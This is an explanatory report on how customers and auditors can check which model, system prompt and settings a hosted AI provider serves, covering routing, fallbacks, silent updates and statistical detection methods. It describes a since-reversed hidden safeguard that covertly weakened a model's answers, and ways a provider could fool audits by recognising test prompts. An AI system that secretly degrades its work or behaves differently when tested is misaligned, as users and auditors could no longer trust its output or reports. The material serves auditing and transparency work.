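# Verifying which model and instructions a hosted AI provider actually serves

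## What stands between a question and a hosted answer

A hosted AI service is a language model that a company (the provider) runs on its own or rented machines and offers to others over the internet, through either a chat product or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The customer sends text and gets text back, and the provider controls everything in between. The customer therefore has to trust the provider about which model wrote an answer, which instructions that model had, and whether other customers get the same. Customers can rarely run the model themselves instead. Many developers never release their models, and some public ones, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, are too large for most users to run, as *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out.

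Providers publish a lot about their models, but little of it can be linked to the service they run. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that serve their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model behind an API reply was the one in the safety report. The reply may include a model name, but the provider writes that name, and no public mechanism ties it to the software that ran.

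### The path of one request

When a user types a question into a chat app, the service looks up the account before any model reads the question. The user's plan determines which models are available. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), free users of ChatGPT got GPT-5.6 Luna by default that August, while Plus and Pro subscribers got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. The service may also add notes from earlier conversations and a preferred tone of voice to the question. The provider can change these additions, or enrol the account in an experiment, without showing anything new on the screen.

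The request then reaches the router, the software that picks a model to answer it. In 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT's router was moving sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. From March 2026, paying users who hit their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking were switched to GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select from the menu. OpenAI announced both arrangements, but a provider could switch models without telling users. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, reviewed the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs and found that none returned a portable record of the whole route with each answer. They offered only parts of one. OpenAI's API, for instance, returns the service tier that handled a request, which can differ from the tier the customer asked for.

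Safety classifiers are models that score a request for signs of misuse. The service may refuse a request that scores high, or pass it to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with some requests to Claude Fable 5. The provider can retrain a classifier or change its threshold at any time. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the trained model behind an ID stays fixed, but the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around it can change. Anthropic tells customers that such a change is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently.

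The model then reads the system prompt, instructions that the operator places before the user's message and usually keeps hidden. Small edits to this prompt can affect the model's performance. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and that the company removed the line after four days. The change did not affect customers who called the same models through the API.

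The provider also decides how long a reasoning model works before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings and accidentally shortened a third, Extended. Until February 4, subscribers who had chosen Extended got less thinking time than it was supposed to provide. The release note that lists the January changes is also dated February 4.

### Tokens, probabilities and precision

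Next come the model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set in training and define the model. If the weights are open, an outsider can download them and build a reference copy, which is a trusted running copy to compare against the hosted model. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model, because its weights stay with the developer and the hosts it chooses.

A model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The table shows invented probabilities for the token after "For breakfast she ate", with a vocabulary of three tokens.

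| Next token | Probability, temperature 1 | Logprob | Probability, temperature 0.5 | Probability, temperature 2 | Quantized copy, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 0.70 | −0.357 | 0.907 | 0.523 | 0.68 |
| eggs | 0.20 | −1.609 | 0.074 | 0.279 | 0.21 |
| porridge | 0.10 | −2.303 | 0.019 | 0.198 | 0.11 |

A token's logprob is the natural logarithm of its probability. Temperature controls how likely the software is to pick a token other than the most probable one. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token. Another common setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, toast and eggs are enough, so porridge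 is excluded.

These decoding settings change the text without changing the weights, as do faults in the code that applies them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an error that surfaced in August 2025 and sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, which would be "toast" in the table.

Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. It saves memory and money and shifts the probabilities a little, as in the last column. Someone who saw only the text would need thousands of answers to notice that the probability of "toast" had fallen from 70% to 68%. With logprobs, a single reply shows the difference, −0.386 instead of −0.357. An auditor still has to allow for some variation, because the same weights can give slightly different numbers on different hardware or under different load. In March 2025, only seven of the eleven providers listed in *Are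 You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) returned any logprobs. Hosts also seldom state their precision. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI stated it for each model.

Finally, a filter may check the finished answer and block it or cut it short. Microsoft's Azure applies content filtering to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not have that filter, so the same model can behave differently on the two services.

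### Names that stay put and names that move

A model name may refer to a snapshot, a version that the provider promises to keep fixed, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point at something newer. The name does not reliably show which it is. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot even though it has no date in its name, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page describes snapshots as a way to lock in consistent behavior, but the only entry in its list is the alias chat-latest, which OpenAI updated again in October 2026. When DeepSeek retired V4 Flash, it kept the old name working for a time and routed requests to V4.1 Flash. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases in nineteen months under DeepSeek's older name deepseek-chat.

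Practice also differs between a company's API and its chat product. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, wrote in a 2025 comment reproduced by Simon Willison that the company never silently changes a model in the API, with chatgpt-4o-latest as an explicit exception. In ChatGPT, OpenAI does replace models without changing their names. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August 6, 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to a new version in ordinary chats and to the July version in the programming tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI publicly documented this, but users could not have told from the name alone.

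### Four claims to check

A customer may doubt any of four claims about a provider's service. The identity claim is that the named model wrote the answer. The instructions claim is that the model worked under the system prompt the provider describes. The stability claim is that nothing has changed since some earlier date, and the equal treatment claim is that other users get the same service.

Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. A provider that has served a cheaper substitute model from the start will pass every test of stability. A provider with the right weights can still add a prompt that spoils or steers the answers. *AgentProv* (2026) also reports that providers' own system prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for swapping the model, because added instructions change the wording of answers much as a new model would. It instead proposes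 monitoring which software tools a model picks, since injected prompts affect those choices less.

Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. When Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a system prompt that called them Meta's LLaMA, far fewer of their answers named the true developer. Direct questions about size or precision got correct answers less than 5% of the time.

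An auditor sees only their own traffic, so it is especially hard to infer that other users get the same service. In August 2025 a fault at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server tended to be sent there again. An auditor whose requests all went to the right servers would have reported a healthy service. A dishonest provider could mislead an auditor in the same way on purpose, by recognizing well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

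### What a statistical test can establish

The software draws tokens at random, so an honest provider can return different answers to the same question. An auditor therefore needs statistics to distinguish random variation from a change in the model or instructions. A hypothesis test starts by assuming that the provider is honest (the null hypothesis) and measures how surprising the answers would be under that assumption.

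Suppose an auditor sends the breakfast prompt 100 times and decides beforehand to accuse the provider if toast comes back 62 times or fewer. The real model averages 70, but it will score 62 or lower by chance about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. Power is the chance of catching a real difference, and it depends on how big the difference is. Against a weaker model that picks toast half the time, the power is above 99%. If the provider sends only a tenth of its requests to that weaker model, the average falls to 68 and the power to about 12%. The quantized copy in the table also averages 68, so counting toast can't distinguish it from the partial swap, however many requests the auditor sends.

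The test can also flag an honest provider because of its settings. A provider that ran the right model at temperature 2 would fail about 98% of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, argues that an audit should treat a range of configurations as honest, including different temperatures, penalties on repeated words and default system prompts. It requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% at every honest endpoint it tests (an endpoint is one address where a provider offers one model). This tolerance can reduce the audit's power to detect substitution, since a real substitute may fall inside the permitted range.

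In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for Llama models and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had released. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce only one or two flags if all 31 served Meta's weights. Most of the 11 therefore did differ, but the test does not show why.

### Why providers change things

Cost is the obvious reason a provider might substitute a different model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama is cheaper to run than the 405-billion-parameter one, and a quantized copy is cheaper than the original. A busy service may also shift requests to a variant with spare capacity. Anthropic has denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot check the denial, though it came with an unusually detailed account of three faults that would explain the complaints. In March 2026, the company lowered Claude Code's default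 reasoning effort to speed up responses, because long thinking made the program look frozen. It explained the change inside the product and reversed it a month later after users objected.

Providers have some reason not to describe a new safety filter in detail, since the description would also help people trying to get around it. Repairs also change behavior, sometimes for the worse. Anthropic exposed the fault that dropped the most probable token while fixing an earlier precision problem. Whoever writes the system prompt can also bias answers towards a product or a politician, and edits to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok have made this worry concrete.

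Intent matters for blame. A mistaken change is one the provider did not mean to make, like the cut to Extended thinking. With an undisclosed change, the provider knows what it has done but does not tell users. It becomes deception when the provider also misleads them, for example by billing for one model while running another, or by hiding the swap from auditors. Abraham and Bucknall use "silent update" for any change that materially affects behavior without public disclosure, whatever the motive. This is the workable definition for outside testers, because they can establish a difference from the replies but almost never a motive.

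### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders can gather evidence of observed behavior without the provider's help by sending requests and studying the replies. However, six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly extend to it.

Disclosure is whatever the provider publishes, such as changelogs, system prompts and safety reports. It can cover things that no test would reveal, but it depends on the provider being candid and keeping good records. Eight of the nine companies kept a changelog, but far fewer used it to record changes in the behavior of existing models.

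Proof or inspection requires more from the provider, which must let someone recompute its answers, run the model on hardware that signs a statement about the software it has loaded, supply a mathematical proof of the computation, or admit an auditor. The hosting company Replicate already takes a modest step in this direction in its commercial service. It labels each deployment with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and an evaluator can later use that hash to request the same version. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the label.

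## Routing, fallback models and hidden weakening under one model name

A single model name can refer to a service that runs several models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in August 2025, combined a fast model for most questions with a slower reasoning model. A router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and explicit cues such as "think hard about this". Two people could therefore ask GPT-5 nearly the same question and get answers from different models.

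In September 2025, OpenAI began routing distressed conversations to reasoning models, which it expected to handle them better. This routing applied to single messages and could override the user's choice of model. OpenAI told users that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users would think to ask only if they suspected a switch.

In 2026, Anthropic routed requests for Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model to keep certain abilities away from users.

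### Fable 5's visible fallbacks

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. Vetted partners that defend important software got Claude Mythos 5, and the general public got Claude Fable 5, which has extra classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, describes these classifiers.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, would answer in Fable's place on three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers cautious, and most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, went to Opus 4.8. The company put the overall fallback rate at under 5% of sessions and promised to tell users every time it happened.

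Accounts of the launch disagree about whether users could always see the switch. According to the system card, its visibility depended on how users accessed the model.

| Way of reaching Fable 5 | What happened to a flagged request | How the customer could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | Opus 4.8 answered | The app named the model that answered |
| API, default setting | The API refused it | The reply gave a reason and a category |
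| API, with fallback turned on | A designated fallback model answered | The reply recorded the fallback |
| Some other Claude interfaces | Opus 4.8 answered, and customers could not change this | The software emitted a "session event" |

The last row probably explains the disagreement. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded each switch as a log event separate from the answer's text. Anthropic therefore disclosed the cybersecurity and biology fallbacks on every route, but a tester who saved only the answers would have attributed Opus's answers to Fable.

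### The safeguard that users were not meant to see

The launch announcement left out a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described only in the 319-page system card. It limited Fable's usefulness for developing frontier language models, including work on pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Willison (2026) quoted the original passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would become less effective rather than fall back to a different model.

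Anthropic gave three examples of how it could do this. In prompt modification, software rewrites the request or adds instructions to it before the model reads it. A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to make some behavior more or less likely. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a provider can attach to the main model for selected requests.

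A provider can modify the prompt, apply a steering vector or add extra weights without using a false model name. If it modifies the prompt, the advertised weights still produce the answer, but under instructions the user doesn't know about. A steering vector leaves the stored weights and the prompt unchanged. Extra weights alter the model, though a provider could reasonably argue that it is still the same model with a small addition.

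Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. An auditor who sent 1,000 requests resembling ordinary traffic would have had about a 26% chance of triggering it at least once. But if all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests.

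An auditor who guessed the topic could have limited the questions to training infrastructure. But according to the passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected the model to behave normally except that it would be less effective at this work. The weakened answers would have looked like honest attempts, and the public had no unrestricted copy to compare them with. Critics learned of the safeguard by reading the system card, and Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage.

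### The objections and the reversal

Anthropic had a safety reason for the restriction itself. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical barrier would also stop developers willing to break those terms.

Anthropic explained the secrecy in a June 11 statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that building one takes time. Hiding the safeguard, it said, allowed it to target requests more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. The argument has some force, because users who see a refusal can keep rewording the request until it works,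 but they may not notice when they get a plausible but weaker answer.

People the safeguard catches by mistake are not told either. Dean Ball, one of several critics quoted by WinBuzzer, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user. He said it could silently damage work like his own and might interest antitrust regulators. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, objected to losing access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Will Brown, research lead at the AI company Prime Intellect, said Anthropic seemed to be starting to keep others from advancing as it had.

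The critics had the better argument about errors. Researchers couldn't report false positives they weren't told about, so outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's belief that there were few. Someone comparing models on a training problem would also have mistaken Fable's weakened answers for its real ability, and might have based engineering decisions on them.

On June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic told WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and the API would return a reason for refusing. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, though Willison would have preferred it to be dropped.

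Anthropic recorded the reversal in a changelog at the front of the system card but also replaced the original description, so readers of the revised card need quotations such as Willison's for the exact original wording. Press reports are unreliable on what the original policy was. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, which the original passage ruled out. WinBuzzer describes the hidden safeguard as a defense against distillation, but distillation was one of the subjects with a visible fallback.

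### What independent testers could not measure

Even the visible fallbacks complicated evaluations of Fable 5, because testers had to decide how to score the questions it didn't answer. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, counted Opus's answers as part of Fable's score. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and the blended score put Fable in first place.

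Vals AI, another independent tester, published one set of scores for Fable that included Opus's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. Fable's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th.

The GPQA figures show customers roughly what to expect from the service with fallback on and with it off. Neither measures how well Fable itself answers graduate science questions, because the higher figure includes answers from Opus and the lower one counts a classifier's refusals as wrong answers.

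Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, splits its results by whether Fable handled the whole task. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus. This doesn't give a clean comparison of the two models either, because the classifiers determined which tasks stayed with Fable, and the science tasks they diverted may have been harder or easier than the rest.

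Testing Mythos 5 would have avoided the classifiers, but Anthropic had not released it to the public, so the score would have been for a service that ordinary customers couldn't buy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic required all Fable prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions.

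Testers can at least name the models that should take over when Fable 5 refuses, using an option in Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

### How fallback works now

Anthropic's apps, including Claude Code, now show a notice when the model changes and label the answer with the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Opus 5 takes over for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

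The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback, and two users who ask the same question may get different models.

On the API, refusal is still the default. A refused request produces a normal reply with a category such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm", though the category is sometimes empty. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that developers can name up to three fallback models, or let Anthropic choose one based on the requested model and the category. Anthropic doesn't publish these default routes for each model, so a developer has to read the reply to find out which model answered. Only a classifier's refusal triggers a fallback, so if the requested model is overloaded, the developer gets an error.

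Anthropic also discourages probing by charging for requests that it refuses in three categories (biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning), even if the model has produced no output. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose categories where it measures few false positives, but it also charges researchers whom the classifier flags by mistake.

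### Redirecting a retired model

Providers also redirect requests when they want to stop running a model. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) announced that from September 14 it would send every request for deepseek-v4-pro to V4.1 Flash until it launched V4.1 Pro. It said that tests by several parties had put V4.1 Flash ahead of V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed. Customers would pay Flash's price, which for output was about 30% of V4 Pro's, based on the price list in *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

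DeepSeek gave notice on its website and by email. Hacker News user lionkor posted the email in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*. It invited customers to compare the two models and report any problems, though they had only a few days to do so.

A cheaper model with better average scores can still break a product that depends on the old one. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) gathered some objections to the switch. One developer said that people who had validated a workflow on V4 Pro might not want to start testing it on Flash in production. Another, who runs education software, said that each new model follows safety instructions slightly differently, so every change means reviewing the content again.

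On September 11, three days before the change was due, DeepSeek abandoned its announced plan to redirect V4 Pro requests to another model, citing demand from users. IT之家 reported that V4 Pro would remain available after September 14 at the same price.

When a provider retires a model without a redirect, programs that use the old name stop working, and the error alerts customers to the change. With a redirect, the programs keep running, and a customer who overlooked the email may not notice the change. When the hosting service CloudBase retired its older DeepSeek V4 Flash, it asked customers to change the model name in their code by September 27, 2026. It would then redirect anyone who had not done so to deepseek-v4-flash-0731 and charge that model's price.

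DeepSeek's own customers had less information when the company updated V4 Flash that summer. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, customers could get the July 31 version by using the existing name, deepseek-v4-flash. When DeepSeek fully released V4 Pro in August, it likewise told API customers that the model names had not changed.

### What the "model" field tells a customer

An API reply often includes a "model" field, which in Anthropic's API names the model that produced the returned message. If Fable 5 refuses a request and Opus 4.8 answers, the field reads claude-opus-4-8, even though the customer asked for claude-fable-5. The reply also marks the handoff and lists each attempt with the number of tokens it used. A developer can use these records to count fallbacks, check a bill or explain a sudden change in quality.

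When an answer is streamed, a program that reads the model name only from the first piece can log the wrong model. The first piece names the requested model. If a classifier then interrupts that model, the fallback model continues the same answer, and its name appears only in the handoff marker and the final usage record.

For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's API sends further requests in that conversation straight to the model that took over, if those requests have fallback turned on. These replies carry no handoff marker, because no model refused on that turn. The developer has to check the model field or the list of attempts to see which model replied.

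Even an accurate model name may reveal little about how an answer was produced. If a provider updates the weights but keeps the name, as DeepSeek did in July, replies from before and after the update can carry the same name. Under Fable 5's original hidden safeguard, the field could accurately have read claude-fable-5 on every weakened answer. A correct name also wouldn't reveal a technical fault, such as the misconfigured servers that degraded some of Anthropic's answers in 2025.

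The more basic problem is that the provider fills in the field itself, and nothing ties it to the weights that ran. In Anthropic's handoff marker, the name of the model that first refused is copied from the customer's request. A digital signature on the reply would not fix this, because it would prove only that the provider wrote the label, but it would make a false label harder for the provider to disown in a dispute.

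## Measuring how a hosted model changes over time

A provider can change a model and keep its name, so an auditor checking the stability claim has to compare answers from different dates. The obvious way is to ask the same questions some months apart and score both sets of answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with the models behind ChatGPT. Its best-known result depended heavily on the choice of questions.

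### The prime-number dispute

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's API. In one task, they asked the models to think step by step and decide whether a number such as 17077 was prime. In the first version of the paper, all 500 test numbers were prime, and GPT-4 did far worse in June than in March. Many users already suspected OpenAI of weakening the model to save money and saw the paper as confirmation.

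Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* by testing the snapshots on 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller whole numbers. The March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always answered "composite". On a test that contains only primes, this switch looks like a large drop in accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task.

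In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites, and its accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June figure is consistent with the reply, because a model that calls every number composite would get half of this set right. The March figure looks too high for a model that only guesses, but the choice of composites may explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that checked only the last digit, calling numbers divisible by 2 or 5 composite and all others prime, would also have scored about 84%.

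Nobody disputed that the June GPT-4 snapshot, unlike the March one, did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Its average reply was four characters long, down from 638 in March. Asking for the steps raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made no difference in June.

Some of the other changes came from how answers were scored. The March GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then reason to the conclusion "prime", which counted as a wrong answer. The June version put the reasoning first, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On programming tasks, the June GPT-4 added text around its code. In the first version of the paper, a reply that would not run as written counted as a failure, and the code itself was not checked for correctness.

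Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capabilities from its behavior. A model gets its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which developers don't repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which of those capabilities a given prompt brings out. The prime-number test showed that GPT-4 behaved differently in June, but it could not show that the model had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a customer whose software has stopped working may not care about the difference. However, an auditor who reports a lower score as a loss of capability overstates the result.

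The study also compared two snapshots that OpenAI had labelled as different versions, so it measured how much an announced update can change a model's answers. It is not evidence that OpenAI changed a model in secret.

### Baselines and the cost of benchmarks

Before concluding that a model has changed, an auditor needs to know how often an unchanged model answers the same question differently. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that Chen and colleagues measured this and found 2.8% and 7.0% disagreement when they asked the same version again. Some of their results are far above those rates. When they asked GPT-4 to count certain numbers in an interval, 67.6% of its answers changed between March and June.

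Kaplan also describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, which OpenAI could point at updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between the tests. This is a clearer case of drift than the 2023 comparison because the name stayed the same. Kaplan objects that none of the studies in this line of research reports the smallest change it could have detected, so a finding of "no change" is hard to interpret.

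Two tests a few months apart also can't show when a change happened, or reveal one that the provider reversed before the second test. *ChatLog* (2023) was an early attempt at closer tracking, with monthly and daily records of ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks. Another project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). That is a small bill for a company, but it covered only five models, and the gateway OpenRouter listed 813 endpoints.

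### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues propose a method that needs one output token per request. It works on endpoints that return logprobs for the most likely tokens, usually the top 5 to 20.

1. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the logprobs that come back.
2. The auditor repeats the request several times in each of the two periods to be compared.
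3. For each token, the auditor averages the logprob over the first period and again over the second. If a reply leaves a token out, the auditor fills in the lowest logprob in that reply, since the missing value can't be higher.
4. The auditor takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and averages these differences over all *n* tokens:

   S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

   where aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average logprobs in the first and second periods.
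5. To find out whether S is larger than chance would produce, the auditor runs a permutation test. This means pooling the replies from both periods, shuffling them into two random groups of equal size, and computing S again, many times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

In the breakfast example, the original model gave toast, eggs and porridge probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the quantized copy gave them 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11. The logprobs differ by 0.029, 0.049 and 0.095, so their average, S, is about 0.058. Logprobs vary between identical requests, so one reply from each period isn't enough, and the auditor needs averages and a test.

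The prompt "x" can reveal a change made for an unrelated purpose because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its output probabilities on almost any prompt. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point.

To measure how small a change logprob tracking can catch, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They fine-tuned some, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one (guessing gives 0.5). Logprob tracking reached 0.915. A set of 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and model equality testing, which compares samples of longer answers, reached 0.670.

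Logprob tracking's margin over the algebra questions is within the statistical uncertainty, but its advantages in price and sensitivity to small changes are clearer. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year with logprob tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing. Logprob tracking also reliably detected a change when about 0.1% of a model's weights were deleted, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and half for model equality testing. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights and changes the model much less.

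### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Starting in mid-2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints at ten providers. They identified 37 suspected changes.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
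| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Each hour, the researchers compared two adjacent windows of 24 replies. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. The threshold had to be strict because, at one comparison an hour, 42.8 endpoint-years come to about 375,000 comparisons, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms.

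Keeping false alarms so rare meant that the survey could detect only large changes. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens became more or less likely by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The survey would have missed the quantized breakfast model, whose S was 0.058. We therefore can't infer the survey's sensitivity from the laboratory results, and providers may have made many smaller changes that it missed.

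Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This is partly because hosts of open models supplied most of the endpoints, but the rates also differed. OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own closed models, together had one change in 9.7 endpoint-years, while the other eight providers had 36 in about 33 endpoint-years. Publishing a model's weights evidently doesn't prevent the hosted service from changing, since a host can change the precision, the serving software or the prompt format.

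The absence of detected changes at OpenAI's endpoints is unlikely to be luck. If they had changed at the average rate, the expected number of changes would have been about six, and the chance of none about one in 400. The result doesn't apply to ChatGPT, but it supports the company's statement that it doesn't silently change models in the API, at least for models that return logprobs and for changes large enough to detect.

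Chauvin and colleagues had no independent record of what the providers did, so they couldn't calculate how many of the 37 alarms were correct. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm, on a Chutes endpoint, probably had a trivial cause. The tokens' names changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a small edit to the software that converts tokens to text.

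This kind of monitoring requires logprobs, which only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter (23%) returned. A provider can also block it. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A dishonest provider could also recognize the repeated "x" prompt and return stored logprobs from before the change. An auditor can counter this by varying the prompts, but that costs more.

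### Border inputs

Most endpoints return only text, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which the text alone would reveal a small change in the model. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token.

At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt gives the same first token nearly every time. A slight change to the weights doesn't alter that token, so the auditor sees no difference. On a border input, where the top tokens are tied, tiny variations in the computed numbers determine which one is returned, so repeated requests give a mixture of first tokens. If the weights change slightly, one token usually moves ahead and the mixture disappears.

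Low temperature magnifies the effect. Before the software computes probabilities, each token has a raw score. If token A's score exceeds token B's by d, and no other token is close, A's probability at temperature T is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

With a tie, d is zero and A comes up half the time at any temperature. If an update raises A's score by 0.01, A's probability at temperature 1 rises only to 50.25%, which an auditor would need more than 100,000 requests to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit on a tied prompt, for almost any small change to the weights, and shrinks to zero on an untied one.

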